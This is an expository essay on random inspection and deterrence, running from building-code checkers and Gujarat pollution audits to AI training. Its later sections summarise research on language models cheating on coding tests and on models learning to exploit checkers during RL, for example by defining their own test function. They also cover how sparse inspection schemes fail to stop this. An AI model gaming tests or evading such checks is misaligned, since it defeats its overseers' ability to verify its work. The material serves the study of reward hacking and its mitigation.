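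### Violations outside the test and the right to know the rule

If none of a check's conditions can reveal a violation, then d = 0 for that check, and the frame passes with probability 1 however many conditions the owner draws. Hiding 200,000 wind directions instead of 200 won't expose a frame that passes only because the physical model's joints are too stiff. A road test that measures only NOx can't detect another pollutant, whatever route the car takes.

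Secrecy also conflicts with a designer's right to know the rule, and an applicant whose frame fails can reasonably ask why. For hidden cases, a fair compromise is for the authority to publish the full range of conditions but keep the particular sample secret. After a rejection, it would disclose the conditions that the frame failed, retire them and draw new ones. This is easy if the conditions come from a random-number generator. If they are scarce earthquake records, the authority must either limit its explanations or accept a weaker guarantee.

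A different kind of condition is harder to keep secret, because an authority that rejected frames for failing an earthquake test absent from the code would be enforcing an unannounced rule. Europe avoided this by announcing the road test and phasing it in, but manufacturers could then design for it. Concawe (2020), a research body of the European oil industry, found that the road test covers a large part of normal driving but that extreme speeds, slow congested traffic and very low temperatures may still challenge cars that pass it. Temperature strongly affects diesel NOx emissions, as *Strong Temperature Dependence for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicle NOx Emissions* (Grange, Farren and colleagues, 2019) showed using measurements of 300,000 vehicles in the United Kingdom. A manufacturer that wants to save money therefore still has a reason to design only for the tested range.

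## Random inspection as a game

A building authority that can't examine every design thoroughly can still examine a few at random. If it examines one frame in ten, it will find at most about a tenth of the unsound frames that the automatic checker accepted. Any larger benefit has to come from deterrence, when firms submit sounder frames because the authority might examine any of them.

Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe it as a contest between an inspector with limited resources, who checks that agreed rules are followed, and a party that may profit from breaking them. They distinguish it from ordinary quality control, where no opponent acts strategically. In the building case, the opponent is the firm that submits the frames, not the program that generates them.

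The subject began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

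### How much inspection deters a violation

Suppose a firm can leave out the steel that resists diagonal wind, because the automatic checker never tests for it. Let b be the firm's saving if nobody notices, and F its loss if an inspector does. The inspector examines each frame with probability q, and an examination reveals the violation with probability d. The firm's expected gain from the violation is

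(1 − qd)b − qdF.

A firm that complies gains nothing, so violating doesn't pay when

qd ≥ b/(b + F).

If the violation saves 10,000 euros and detection costs the firm 90,000 (b = 1 and F = 9), the threshold is 10%. An inspector who catches every violation then has to examine one frame in ten, and an inspector who misses half of them has to examine one in five. If examinations reveal fewer than 10% of violations, even examining every frame won't deter the firm. An inspector who uses the same physical model as the checker can't detect errors in that model, so no fine will deter the firm from exploiting them.

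Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a sound frame. Let α be the probability of this when they examine one, and suppose that it also costs the firm F. The required inspection rate becomes

q ≥ b/[d(b + F) − αF].

If inspections detect half of violations and wrongly penalise one sound frame in ten, the rate rises from 20% to about 24%. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding.

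### Why neither side settles on one action

So far the inspection rate has been a given number, but inspectors also have costs. Let c be the cost of an examination and L the harm from an undetected violation. Suppose that examinations are perfect and prevent the harm.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector examines the frame | Firm 0, inspector −c | Firm −F, inspector −c |
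| Inspector does not examine it | Firm 0, inspector 0 | Firm b, inspector −L |

If the inspector examined every frame, the firm would comply, and the examinations would be a waste of money. If the inspector therefore stopped, the firm would start violating, and examinations would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both act at random.

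The inspector examines a frame with probability b/(b + F), which makes violating and complying equally attractive to the firm. The firm violates with a probability v that makes examining and not examining equally attractive to the inspector. An examination costs c and prevents an expected harm of vL, so

v = c/L.

If an examination costs 5,000 euros and a missed violation does 500,000 euros of harm, the firm violates 1% of the time.

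### Larger fines and fewer inspections

The equilibrium violation rate does not depend on the firm's penalty F. If the penalty rises from 90,000 to 190,000 euros, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the violation rate stays at 1%. If the inspection rate stayed at 10%, the larger penalty would stop all violations. But the inspector would then have no reason to keep examining frames, and would cut back until violating was profitable again.

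The political scientist Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) that the size of the penalty has no effect on crime, and he made this claim the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). It contradicts the economist Gary Becker's well-known argument that very large penalties with very little spending on detection deter crime best. According to Spengler's paper on inspection and corruption, Tsebelis replied that Becker's result holds only when the criminal faces no strategic opponent. Rauhut, in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), suggests that inspectors' reactions could explain why many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime.

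In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) describes the general pattern that when each side tries to outsmart the other, a change in one side's incentives affects only the other side's behaviour. If new software halves the cost of an examination to 2,500 euros, the violation rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the inspection rate stays the same. An authority in this position would do better to cut the cost of examinations than to raise fines.

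The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, if the authority keeps the fine, catching a violation is worth L + F to the inspector, and the violation rate is c/(L + F). Raising the fine from 90,000 to 190,000 euros then lowers the violation rate from about 0.85% to 0.72%. The effect is small because the harm is much larger than the fine.

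The same paper also objects that a mixed equilibrium doesn't determine how rational players will act. The objection is fair, because an indifferent firm has no reason to violate 1% of the time rather than 5%. The claim that fines have no effect is therefore best read as a warning about inspectors who are free to cut back, not as a forecast of violation rates.

### Committing to an inspection rate

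An inspector who can't cut back on inspections does much better. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce the probability of inspection in advance. The inspected party can't answer with a threat of its own, because it has promised to obey the rules and can't openly say it will break them.

If the authority commits to examining slightly more than 10% of frames, violating loses money on average, so the firm complies every time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who commits uses essentially the same inspection rate as one who doesn't, so the improvement comes entirely from the firm's response.

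Without commitment, the inspector loses c, or 5,000 euros, per frame on average. This is as much as examining every frame would cost, since in equilibrium the inspector is indifferent between examining and not examining. With commitment, the only cost is the examinations themselves,

c × b/(b + F),

or about 500 euros per frame. Larger penalties are useful again, because they let the authority commit to a lower rate. With a penalty of 190,000 euros, the cost falls to about 250 euros.

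The promise to examine frames is hard to keep. After several years in which every examined frame was sound, the examinations will look wasteful, and someone will propose cutting the budget. If firms expect the cut, the announcement won't deter them. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel", or some other random device whose probabilities outsiders can verify. An authority could hold a public draw for each batch of frames and write the inspection rate into law.

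In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) extend commitment to an agency with many applicants, such as people claiming welfare benefits. They assume that when several responses are equally good for the applicants, the applicants choose the one that is worst for the agency. In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4. At an audit rate of p, a false claim brings 2 − 4p on average and an honest claim for the smaller payment brings 1, so the two are equal at p = 25%.

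At an inspection rate of exactly 25%, all the applicants may lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. Just above 25%, they all tell the truth, and its payoff is almost 1.875. An inspector should therefore set the rate slightly above the calculated threshold, particularly when the estimates of b and F are rough. This may waste a few examinations, but a rate even a little too low may deter nobody.

Das and colleagues prove that in their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the agency. This is consistent with Tsebelis's result, because the agency in the Das model announces its audit rates and keeps to them. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the agency gains nothing from adjusting the rates to the pattern of claims it receives. One assumption is that no single applicant can affect the overall pattern, which would be doubtful in a city where two or three firms submit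 most of the frames.

### A fixed number of inspections

A budget often covers a fixed number of inspections rather than a percentage of frames. Suppose the authority can examine one of a firm's next ten frames, and the firm learns of the examination when it happens. After that, the firm can violate the rules on every remaining frame without risk of being caught.

von Stengel solves a general version of this game, in which play ends if the inspector catches a violation. With a saving of 1 and a penalty of 9, the best plan gives each of the first nine frames a 1/19 chance of being the one examined, and the tenth frame a 10/19 chance. The tenth gets the most because an early examination leaves the rest of the series unprotected. Even with this plan, a firm that intends a single violation can expect to gain 9/19, or about 47% of what an undetected violation would save. The inspector's plan doesn't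 depend on how many violations have already succeeded, as long as each penalty is proportional to the gain at stake. This makes the plan practical, since an inspector usually doesn't know what happened in the frames that nobody examined.

The authority could instead examine each frame independently with a probability slightly above 10%. This also requires about one examination per ten frames on average, but it deters every violation because every frame faces the same chance of being examined. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could specify an overall frequency of inspection and a public random device instead of a fixed number of inspections. The drawback is that the number of examinations becomes unpredictable, and the authority will sometimes examine three or four frames out of ten.

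The inspector's best plan also depends on what happens after detection. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes a company that must dispose of truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in a river each day. Suppose it has 20 truckloads and 20 days, legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, and the inspector can watch the river on only one day. If the company can carry on after paying a fine, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability one half. In von Stengel's version, where detection ends the game, the same costs give a probability of only 1 in 21. A much smaller risk of detection is enough to deter a company at the start if being caught would end all its later opportunities. A building authority could therefore get more deterrence from the same number of examinations by suspending the firms it catches.

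Dresher's study also raises the problem that someone may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws the sample. Suppose the authority examines 10 of the 100 frames a firm submits each year. If the firm adds 900 simple, sound frames for garden sheds, the chance that the authority examines any particular office frame falls from 10% to 1%. The authority can prevent this by sampling each kind of building separately.

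### What to announce and what to keep secret

Announcing the inspection rate is different from announcing what the inspector will examine. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear considered when to keep the targets of inspection secret. If there are many police officers or the fines are high, it is best to keep the officers' positions secret, because drivers will then obey the speed limit everywhere. If there are few officers and the fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed on every road, so it is better to announce the positions and at least slow drivers down there. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school examinations. Students who find learning easy will study the whole subject for an unpredictable test, but those who find it very hard may learn more if their teacher tells them what the test will cover.

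Suppose a building code has 100 clauses, and violating each one saves the firm 1 if undetected and costs it 9 if detected. An inspector who can test 20 clauses should choose them at random and keep the choice secret. Each clause then has a 20% chance of being tested, above the 10% at which the firm would break even on a violation, so the firm complies with all 100. If the inspector announced the 20 clauses, the firm would comply with only those.

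If the inspector secretly picks only five of the 100 clauses to test, each has a 5% chance of being tested, and the firm violates all 100. If the inspector announces the five, the firm complies with those five. The inspector can do better by announcing a list of 45 clauses and secretly drawing the five tests from it. Each clause on the list then has an 11% chance of being tested, so the firm complies with all 45. The inspector should put the clauses that protect lives on the list first.

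This calculation treats every clause as equally tempting to violate. The computer scientist Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues studied a more general problem in their papers on audit games (2013 and 2015), in which an auditor divides a limited number of inspections among different targets. Das and colleagues note that the auditor in these games can also adjust the punishment. Suppose a city receives 100 office frames and 100 tower frames a year, and a violation saves 1 on an office and 3 on a tower. With a penalty of 9, the thresholds are 10% and 25%, so the city needs about 35 examinations. With a penalty of 19, they are 5% and about 14%, so it needs only 19. A city that can do only 20 could therefore deter both kinds of violation by raising the penalty. But it shouldn't raise penalties without limit, because inspectors make mistakes, and a very large penalty for a sound frame could drive careful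 firms out of business.

### Private tests that leak

*Strategic Evaluation*, a recent paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies these ideas to the evaluation of AI systems. It models an evaluator who wants a language model to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to improve the model on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that any such scheme falls short of the social optimum in some cases.

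If the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set, the developer doesn't know which tasks are in the set, so it trains the model for every task it thinks might be included, even some the evaluator has never heard of. Similarly, a firm that suspects an inspector might test for diagonal wind has a reason to design for it, even if the inspector hasn't thought of it.

The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that the shortfall from the social optimum is at most

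4B × TV,

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer is sure that the evaluator tests only English, it will train the model only for English, and secrecy will achieve nothing.

Each round of testing also reveals some of the tasks. If the evaluator tests k tasks per round, the developer has seen kt results after t rounds. If it started with accurate beliefs about all N tasks, the limit on the shortfall becomes

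4B × kt/(kt + N).

Testing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, since the variance of an average score is roughly proportional to 1/k. With 1,000 tasks and 10 tests per round, the upper limit on the shortfall is about 0.36B after 10 rounds. After 34 rounds the limit exceeds B and is no longer informative, because the shortfall can never be more than B. The actual shortfall may be smaller than the limit. Truong and colleagues conclude that drawing new tests from the same distribution is not enough in the long run and that the evaluator must keep discovering new kinds of task.

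Unlike Lazear's drivers, their developer always trains the model as well as it can for the tests it expects, so an unpredictable test never makes it give up. A firm that can save money by violating a clause may well violate it if the chance of a test is too small.

### Firms that adapt to repeated audits

A random inspection schedule is useless if the firm can find out which rounds were drawn. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a fairness score for its AI system in each of 12 rounds, as European rules on AI and online platforms might require. In one scheme, the auditor checks four rounds picked by a random number generator, but the firm knows the generator's seed and can work out which four. It reports honestly in those rounds and adds 0.05 to its score in the other eight, so the auditor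 never finds a discrepancy.

If the auditor draws the four audit rounds privately, the firm can no longer be sure of avoiding them. If it exaggerates in three of the 12 rounds, there is only about a 25% chance that none of those three is audited. Burnat and Davidson's main simulations use schedules that the firm knows, so they describe the worst case for the auditor.

The simulated firm can also make the audits less precise. To allow for sampling error, the auditor tolerates a gap between the reported and true values of about 0.03 when the report is based on 1,000 people and about 0.10 when it is based on 100. A firm that shrinks its sample to 100 when its score is poor can therefore exaggerate by 0.05 and pass even in an audited round. One remedy is to treat any sample below 500 as a violation in itself. Under another scheme, the auditor starts auditing every round after finding a suspicious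 gap. This works against a firm that always exaggerates but not against one that is honest whenever it expects an audit.

Burnat and Davidson wrote the firm's strategies by hand and did not calculate its best response to each scheme. Their simulations show how particular schemes can fail, but not how often real firms would exploit them.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

The best-known field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system for them.

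Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings at the plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent readings put the figure at 59%. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. The more truthful reports also led plants to pollute less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

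The experiment can't show how much of this came from the random back-checks, because the plants in the reformed system got all the changes at once. An auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund has little reason to please a plant, even if nobody repeats the readings. But an auditor whom the plant still chose and paid might keep reporting false readings despite occasional back-checks, if losing the client would cost more than the penalty. The back-checks also tested the auditors' honesty, whereas the inspector in Dresher's and Maschler's games examines the regulated party directly. To isolate the effect of back-checks, researchers would need another group of plants that kept choosing and paying their own auditors, with back-checks as the only change.

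## Whether random inspection can deter a generator

Deterrence works on someone who expects a penalty and changes course to avoid it, as a plant manager in Gujarat can. A search procedure can't do this. An optimiser looking for the cheapest frame the checker will accept compares only costs and the checker's verdicts, so it returns the same frame whether inspectors examine every tenth frame or none.

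A language model might be an exception, because its operator can mention inspections in the instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested this with five models on 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written description. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. Three of the models cheated in 65–86% of their runs, and the other two, both Claude models, never cheated. The notice had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. It was a weak threat because it mentioned no penalty. But it described review as certain, and research on human offenders finds that certainty deters more than severity.

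In a later, exploratory test with seven models, Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the description takes priority over the tests, and the models cheated in none of the 280 runs. Much of the earlier cheating may have come from unclear instructions, which a threat of inspection doesn't fix. *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine AI agents, also found that agents still cheated when they suspected that their honesty was being tested.

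Even if a generator can't anticipate a penalty, random inspection can deter the firm that runs the generator. The results can also change the generator during training and show an authority how many violations escape the checker.

### Changing the generator through training

A developer can include inspection results in the reward that trains the generator. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's economic model of crime this way in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. The generator doesn't have to foresee the penalty, because the learning algorithm applies it afterwards.

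Suppose an accepted frame earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Honest work earns r on average, since some honest frames fail. An exploit, meaning a frame that relies on a checker error, always passes the checker. Inspectors examine it with probability q and recognise it with probability d, and a recognised exploit costs F instead of earning 1. Exploitation stops paying when

(1 − qd) − qdF ≤ r.

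The penalty F must be largest for the hardest buildings, where honest work passes least often. If inspectors examine 10% of accepted frames and recognise 80% of the exploits among them, F must be at least 11.5 when honest work never passes (r = 0) and at least 5.25 when it passes half the time (r = 0.5).

A training program inspects at the rate the developer sets, so the developer avoids the building authority's temptation to cut back on inspections. The problem returns if the inspector is also a model in training. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model that writes programs together with a model that audits them. In their analysis, stronger penalties make the first model more honest, so the auditor gains less from auditing. They had a third program adjust the rewards during training, which reduced confident wrong answers on programming tasks by up to 52%.

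Rare, large penalties also make the training signal noisy. With F = 11.5, an exploit receives a reward of 1 in 92% of cases and −11.5 in the other 8%. The average reward is zero, but inspectors catch nothing in about half of all batches of eight exploits, and training on those batches makes exploitation more likely.

Some learning algorithms also limit the effect of a large penalty. When the one Plesner and colleagues used scores each attempt, it divides by the group's standard deviation, which a huge penalty also raises. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that in a group of eight attempts, the resulting score can't fall below about −2.5, whatever the penalty. In one of their examples, the group contains four exploits and four honest failures, and inspection catches one exploit. The caught exploit scores −2.42, but the three uncaught exploits each score +0.59,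 more than the +0.17 for an honest failure.

### Experiments with occasional inspection

Li and colleagues tested several inspection schemes on Qwen3-4B, a small language model learning to solve programming problems. A program could exploit the checker by defining its own test function, which the checker would run instead of the real tests. Earlier training had taught the model to do this, and about 24% of its programs were exploits. Li and colleagues trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 attempts at each problem, and used the real tests to inspect some of the programs that passed. The table converts their penalties to the scale used above.

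| Passing programs that the real tests examined | Penalty F | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A random third | 1 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, from randomly chosen problems | 1 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, from problems with the fewest passes | 1 | 0–0.2% |
| A fifth, from problems with the fewest passes | 1 | 0.1–0.3% |
| A tenth, from problems with the fewest passes | 1 | 40.2–45.0% |
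| All | 0 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | 1 | 0% |

Random inspection of a third of the passing programs did almost nothing to deter exploits. The real tests detect every exploit they are run on, so by the formula an exploit still earned 0.67 − 0.33, or 0.34, on average. A program can also combine an honest attempt with its own test function. If the honest part is right, inspection brings no penalty, and if it is wrong, the program still earns an average of 0.34 more than a plain failure. The relevant value of r is therefore 0, and F would have to be about 2 to deter the exploit. By the last ten steps, over 90% of the programs in these runs defined their own tests.

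A penalty F that is large enough in theory may still fail to deter exploits. In another pair of runs, Li and colleagues inspected all the passing programs on a random 40% of problems, with F = 4. An exploit then lost 1 on average, yet exploitation persisted in both runs, probably because of the division by the standard deviation. In a group that contains only exploits and failures, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so an inspected group pushes against exploits exactly as hard as an uninspected group pushes towards them. For such groups, inspection must cover more than half of the problems, however large F is.

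Inspecting the problems with the fewest passes worked because the learning algorithm reinforces an exploit most when few other attempts pass. An exploit scores 3.75 if it is the only pass among 16 attempts, but only 0.56 if 12 attempts pass. Inspecting problems with few passes therefore removes far more of the reward for exploitation, and this scheme needed only about half as many inspections as random choice. However, the rule is predictable, and its success depends on the penalty. When a caught exploit earned the same as a failure, exploits spread to problems on which most attempts passed, which were rarely inspected.

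When the budget was a tenth of passing programs, raising F from 1 to 4 helped only briefly. Exploits fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20 but rose to 10.2% by the end of the run. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimiser, exploits reached 44.9% within ten more steps.

They also tried rare, large penalties on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used to study tampering. They inspected a random 28% of passing answers, removed the division by the standard deviation, and raised F to about 6 so that the average reward matched that of inspecting every answer with F = 1. Exploits fell below 1%, but the model's solve rate on new puzzles was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with inspections of the problems with the fewest passes. Inspecting every passing answer with F = 1 lowered the solve rate by at most about two points, which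 suggests that most of the drop came from the noise, not from penalising exploits.

Random inspection has worked better elsewhere. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a very small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each task included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then inspected a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to make exploits less likely, in a way designed not to slow the rise in acceptance. This raised correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from inspecting everything. But on Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues found that the original method ruined their model within one step, and that an adapted version let exploits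 rise to 64.8% of answers.

Removing exploits from the training data is less effective than penalising them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) discarded every exploit before the model could learn from it, but exploitation still emerged in four of ten runs. The remaining data included correct programs that also attempted the exploit, and training reinforced those attempts along with the correct code.

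These experiments used small models, one known exploit per task, and accurate inspections that required few resources. Building inspections are neither cheap nor accurate, and training rewards any exploit they miss.

### Estimating how many violations escape

Random inspection can also measure the checker's failures without changing the generator. The checker's own records can't be used for this. Moya and colleagues prove that the records are identical whether or not all the accepted designs are sound.

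Suppose an authority inspects 300 accepted frames at random and finds no violations. If a share v of accepted frames contained violations that the inspectors would recognise, the chance of finding none would be (1 − v)^300. That chance falls to 5% when v is about 1%, so the authority can be 95% confident that the rate of recognisable violations is below 1%. If inspectors recognise only half of all violations, the limit on the total rate is 2%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of violation, the inspection gives no evidence of how common it is. If the inspectors had found three violations, the limit on the rate of recognisable violations would be about 2.6%.

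The precision depends on the number of inspections, not on the share of frames they cover. A city that accepts 300 frames a year needs one year to reach the 1% limit if it inspects them all, and ten years if it inspects a tenth. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model solving mathematics problems. A method to certify an error rate below a set limit took about 70 answers when it checked every one and about 705 when it checked a random tenth, so it needed about 70 checks either way.

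Ten years is too long, because the estimate applies only to the generator and the search that produced the inspected frames. In the earlier cost example, a firm that submits the first frame to pass submits a violator about once in 900 frames, so 300 inspections have at least a 70% chance of finding nothing. If the firm then submits the cheapest of 10,000 accepted frames each time, nearly every frame it submits will be a violator, even though the generator and the checker have not changed. More training can also change the violation rate quickly. In Li and colleagues' run with the tenfold smaller sample and the larger penalty, an estimate from step 20 would have been about 20 times too low by step 50.

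The authority should record which version of the generator produced each frame and how many candidates the firm tried. It should start a new count when either changes. A firm that updates its generator every month may never submit enough frames from one version for a useful estimate.

### Deterring the firm

A firm can anticipate penalties and choose how long its generator searches. In the same cost example, submitting the cheapest of 10,000 accepted frames instead of the cheapest of 100 saves another 16,000 euros per frame on average, but raises the chance that the frame is in violation from about 5% to almost 100%. If inspectors examine 10% of frames and recognise 80% of violations, the longer search raises the chance of a penalty from about 0.4% to 8%. The extra search is then unprofitable on average if a penalty costs the firm more than about 210,000 euros.

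Random inspection can deter a firm only if the firm realises that a longer search makes a penalty more likely, though it doesn't have to know which error its generator has found. A firm that trusts the checker completely will keep searching. The penalty must also apply without proof of intent, since the firm may never have looked for a violation.

The firm also decides whether to report defects it discovers later. Suppose it finds the same flaw in 20 accepted frames, and inspectors still have an 8% chance of catching it in each one. The chance that they catch it at least once is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%. If being caught would cost the firm 200,000 euros in total, reporting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about 162,000 euros. With a single flawed frame, the limit is 16,000 euros. An authority that wants reports should therefore charge much less for a defect the firm discloses than for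 one inspectors find. It should also keep some chance of inspection after construction, because otherwise a firm whose building is finished has nothing to gain by reporting.

### Violations that nobody inspects

Suppose 20 of 1,000 accepted frames are unsound. Inspectors who examine 10% of frames and recognise 80% of violations will find 1.6 of them on average, which leaves more than 18. Deterrence and training may reduce the number of unsound frames, but inspectors sampling at this rate will still miss an average of 92% of those that remain.

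Random inspection may be acceptable for violations that firms can correct later. If inspectors find a parking space that is too narrow, the authority can search its other accepted designs for the same mistake and order repairs. The collapse of an occupied building can't be corrected later, so inspectors need to check every frame before construction if its failure could kill people.

Full inspection is often justified on cost alone. If one accepted frame in 1,000 is unsound, and an inspection costs 5,000 euros and detects 80% of violations, inspecting every frame pays for itself when an unsound one does more than 6.25 million euros of harm, though it still misses one unsound frame in five.

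## Limiting the search and repairing the checker

Inspection catches unsound frames only after a search has found them and the checker has accepted them. An owner can also make such frames rarer by limiting the search or repairing the checker. A weaker search loses some of the savings on sound frames, and a stricter checker usually rejects some sound frames along with the unsound ones.

### Trying fewer candidates

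Suppose a share p of accepted frames are flawed, and the generator returns the cheapest of n accepted frames. The returned frame can be flawed only if at least one of the n is, which has probability at most np. Choosing the cheapest of n therefore makes a flaw at most n times as likely, even if flawed frames score much better.

In the earlier cost example, about 0.11% of accepted frames violate the requirement. The limit is then 1.1% for the cheapest of 10 and 11% for the cheapest of 100, and the true chances are about half as high. The limit exceeds 100% for the cheapest of 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

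The cheapest of 10 sound frames costs about €101,800 on average, and the cheapest of 10,000 costs €100,002, so the shorter search adds almost 2% to the owner's cost. The limit also depends on the generator staying the same. Revision and training can raise p, so an owner can't count ten rounds of revision as ten candidates.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to weaken a search. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, an ordinary way of producing designs. It ranks those designs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

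Suppose 0.1% of ordinary frames have a serious hidden flaw. The quantilizer draws 1,000 ordinary frames, keeps the cheapest 10% and returns one of those 100 at random. On average, one of the 1,000 frames is flawed. Even if that frame always ranks among the cheapest 100, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 100 chance of returning it. The chance of a flawed result is therefore at most 1%, ten times the base rate.

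In general, a quantilizer makes no design more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer's design ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary design.

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure. It also holds however many frames the quantilizer draws, because a larger sample doesn't change the fraction q. Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a better average score.

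Choosing the cheapest of 10 frames has the same tenfold limit as the quantilizer with q = 10%, but the frames cost slightly more. Suppose all the frames are sound and their costs follow a normal distribution with mean 110 thousand euros and standard deviation 5 thousand. The cheapest of 10 then costs about 102.3 thousand on average, and the quantilizer's random pick from the cheapest 10% costs about 101.2 thousand. The cheapest of 10,000 costs about 90.7 thousand, so the quantilizer gives up more than 10 thousand euros per frame. In the earlier cost example, where no sound frame costs less than 100 thousand, it gives up only about 1 thousand. About 0.6% of the frames it returns there are violators, whereas the cheapest of 10,000 is almost always a violator.

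The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces bad designs. If training on a faulty checker has led a generator to put slender columns in 40% of its frames, the limit for q = 10% is 400%, which is above 100% and so provides no protection. A generator trained to imitate engineers' frames is a safer base, although it will copy the engineers' mistakes and may have few examples to follow for an unusual site.

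The quantilizer also has to choose among whole frames. Suppose a frame has five important columns, and each is unusually thin in one ordinary frame in ten, independently of the others. All five are then thin in only one in 100,000. But a generator that picks each column separately from the thinnest 10% will make all five thin every time.

### Scores that rise and then fall

Both limits describe the worst case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a typical case. They used a large reward model instead of human judges to score a language model's answers, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that scored well on a small reward model, or trained the language model to produce them. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

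For the best of n answers, the gain in the true score closely followed

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models generally gave a higher peak.

The gain can decline gradually after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and is still about 0.93 at n = 1,500, so a search ten times too long loses only about 7% of the benefit. The loss can be much larger when the checker has a blind spot, as in the cost example.

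Later experiments produced similar curves with other checkers. When Plesner and colleagues used a weak language model as the judge, the real score also peaked and then fell. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model on real software tasks. Late in the run, the model still passed many of the tests, but the share of attempts that passed without a known shortcut, such as looking up the official fix, dropped sharply.

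An owner who sees only the checker's verdicts can't tell when compliance with the true requirement has peaked, because the verdicts keep improving afterward. To stop a search or training run at the right time, the owner needs a separate measure of the true requirement, such as a held-out check.

### What a safety margin covers

A safety margin makes the checker stricter than the requirement. If a beam may sag by 1/300 of its span, the owner can set the checker's limit at 1/375. A beam at that limit still complies even if the checker underestimates the real sag by a fifth. The margin has to be in the checker's limit, because a search for low cost removes any strength that the checker doesn't require.

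Margins work well against ordinary noise. In the earlier example with a 5% error in the strength calculation, searching a million frames instead of 10,000 raises the average overestimate only from about 19% to about 24%, so widening the margin by a few percentage points can offset the effect of a search a hundred times larger.

Errors from simplified physics are harder to cover with a safety margin, because they can grow as the search moves towards unusual designs. If a checker ignores the extra bending in a leaning column, a margin of 1.5 is enough only while the load is below a third of the buckling load. The owner could forbid columns that carry more than a tenth of their buckling load and add a small margin. The limit keeps the error below about 11%, but it also excludes some sound slender columns.

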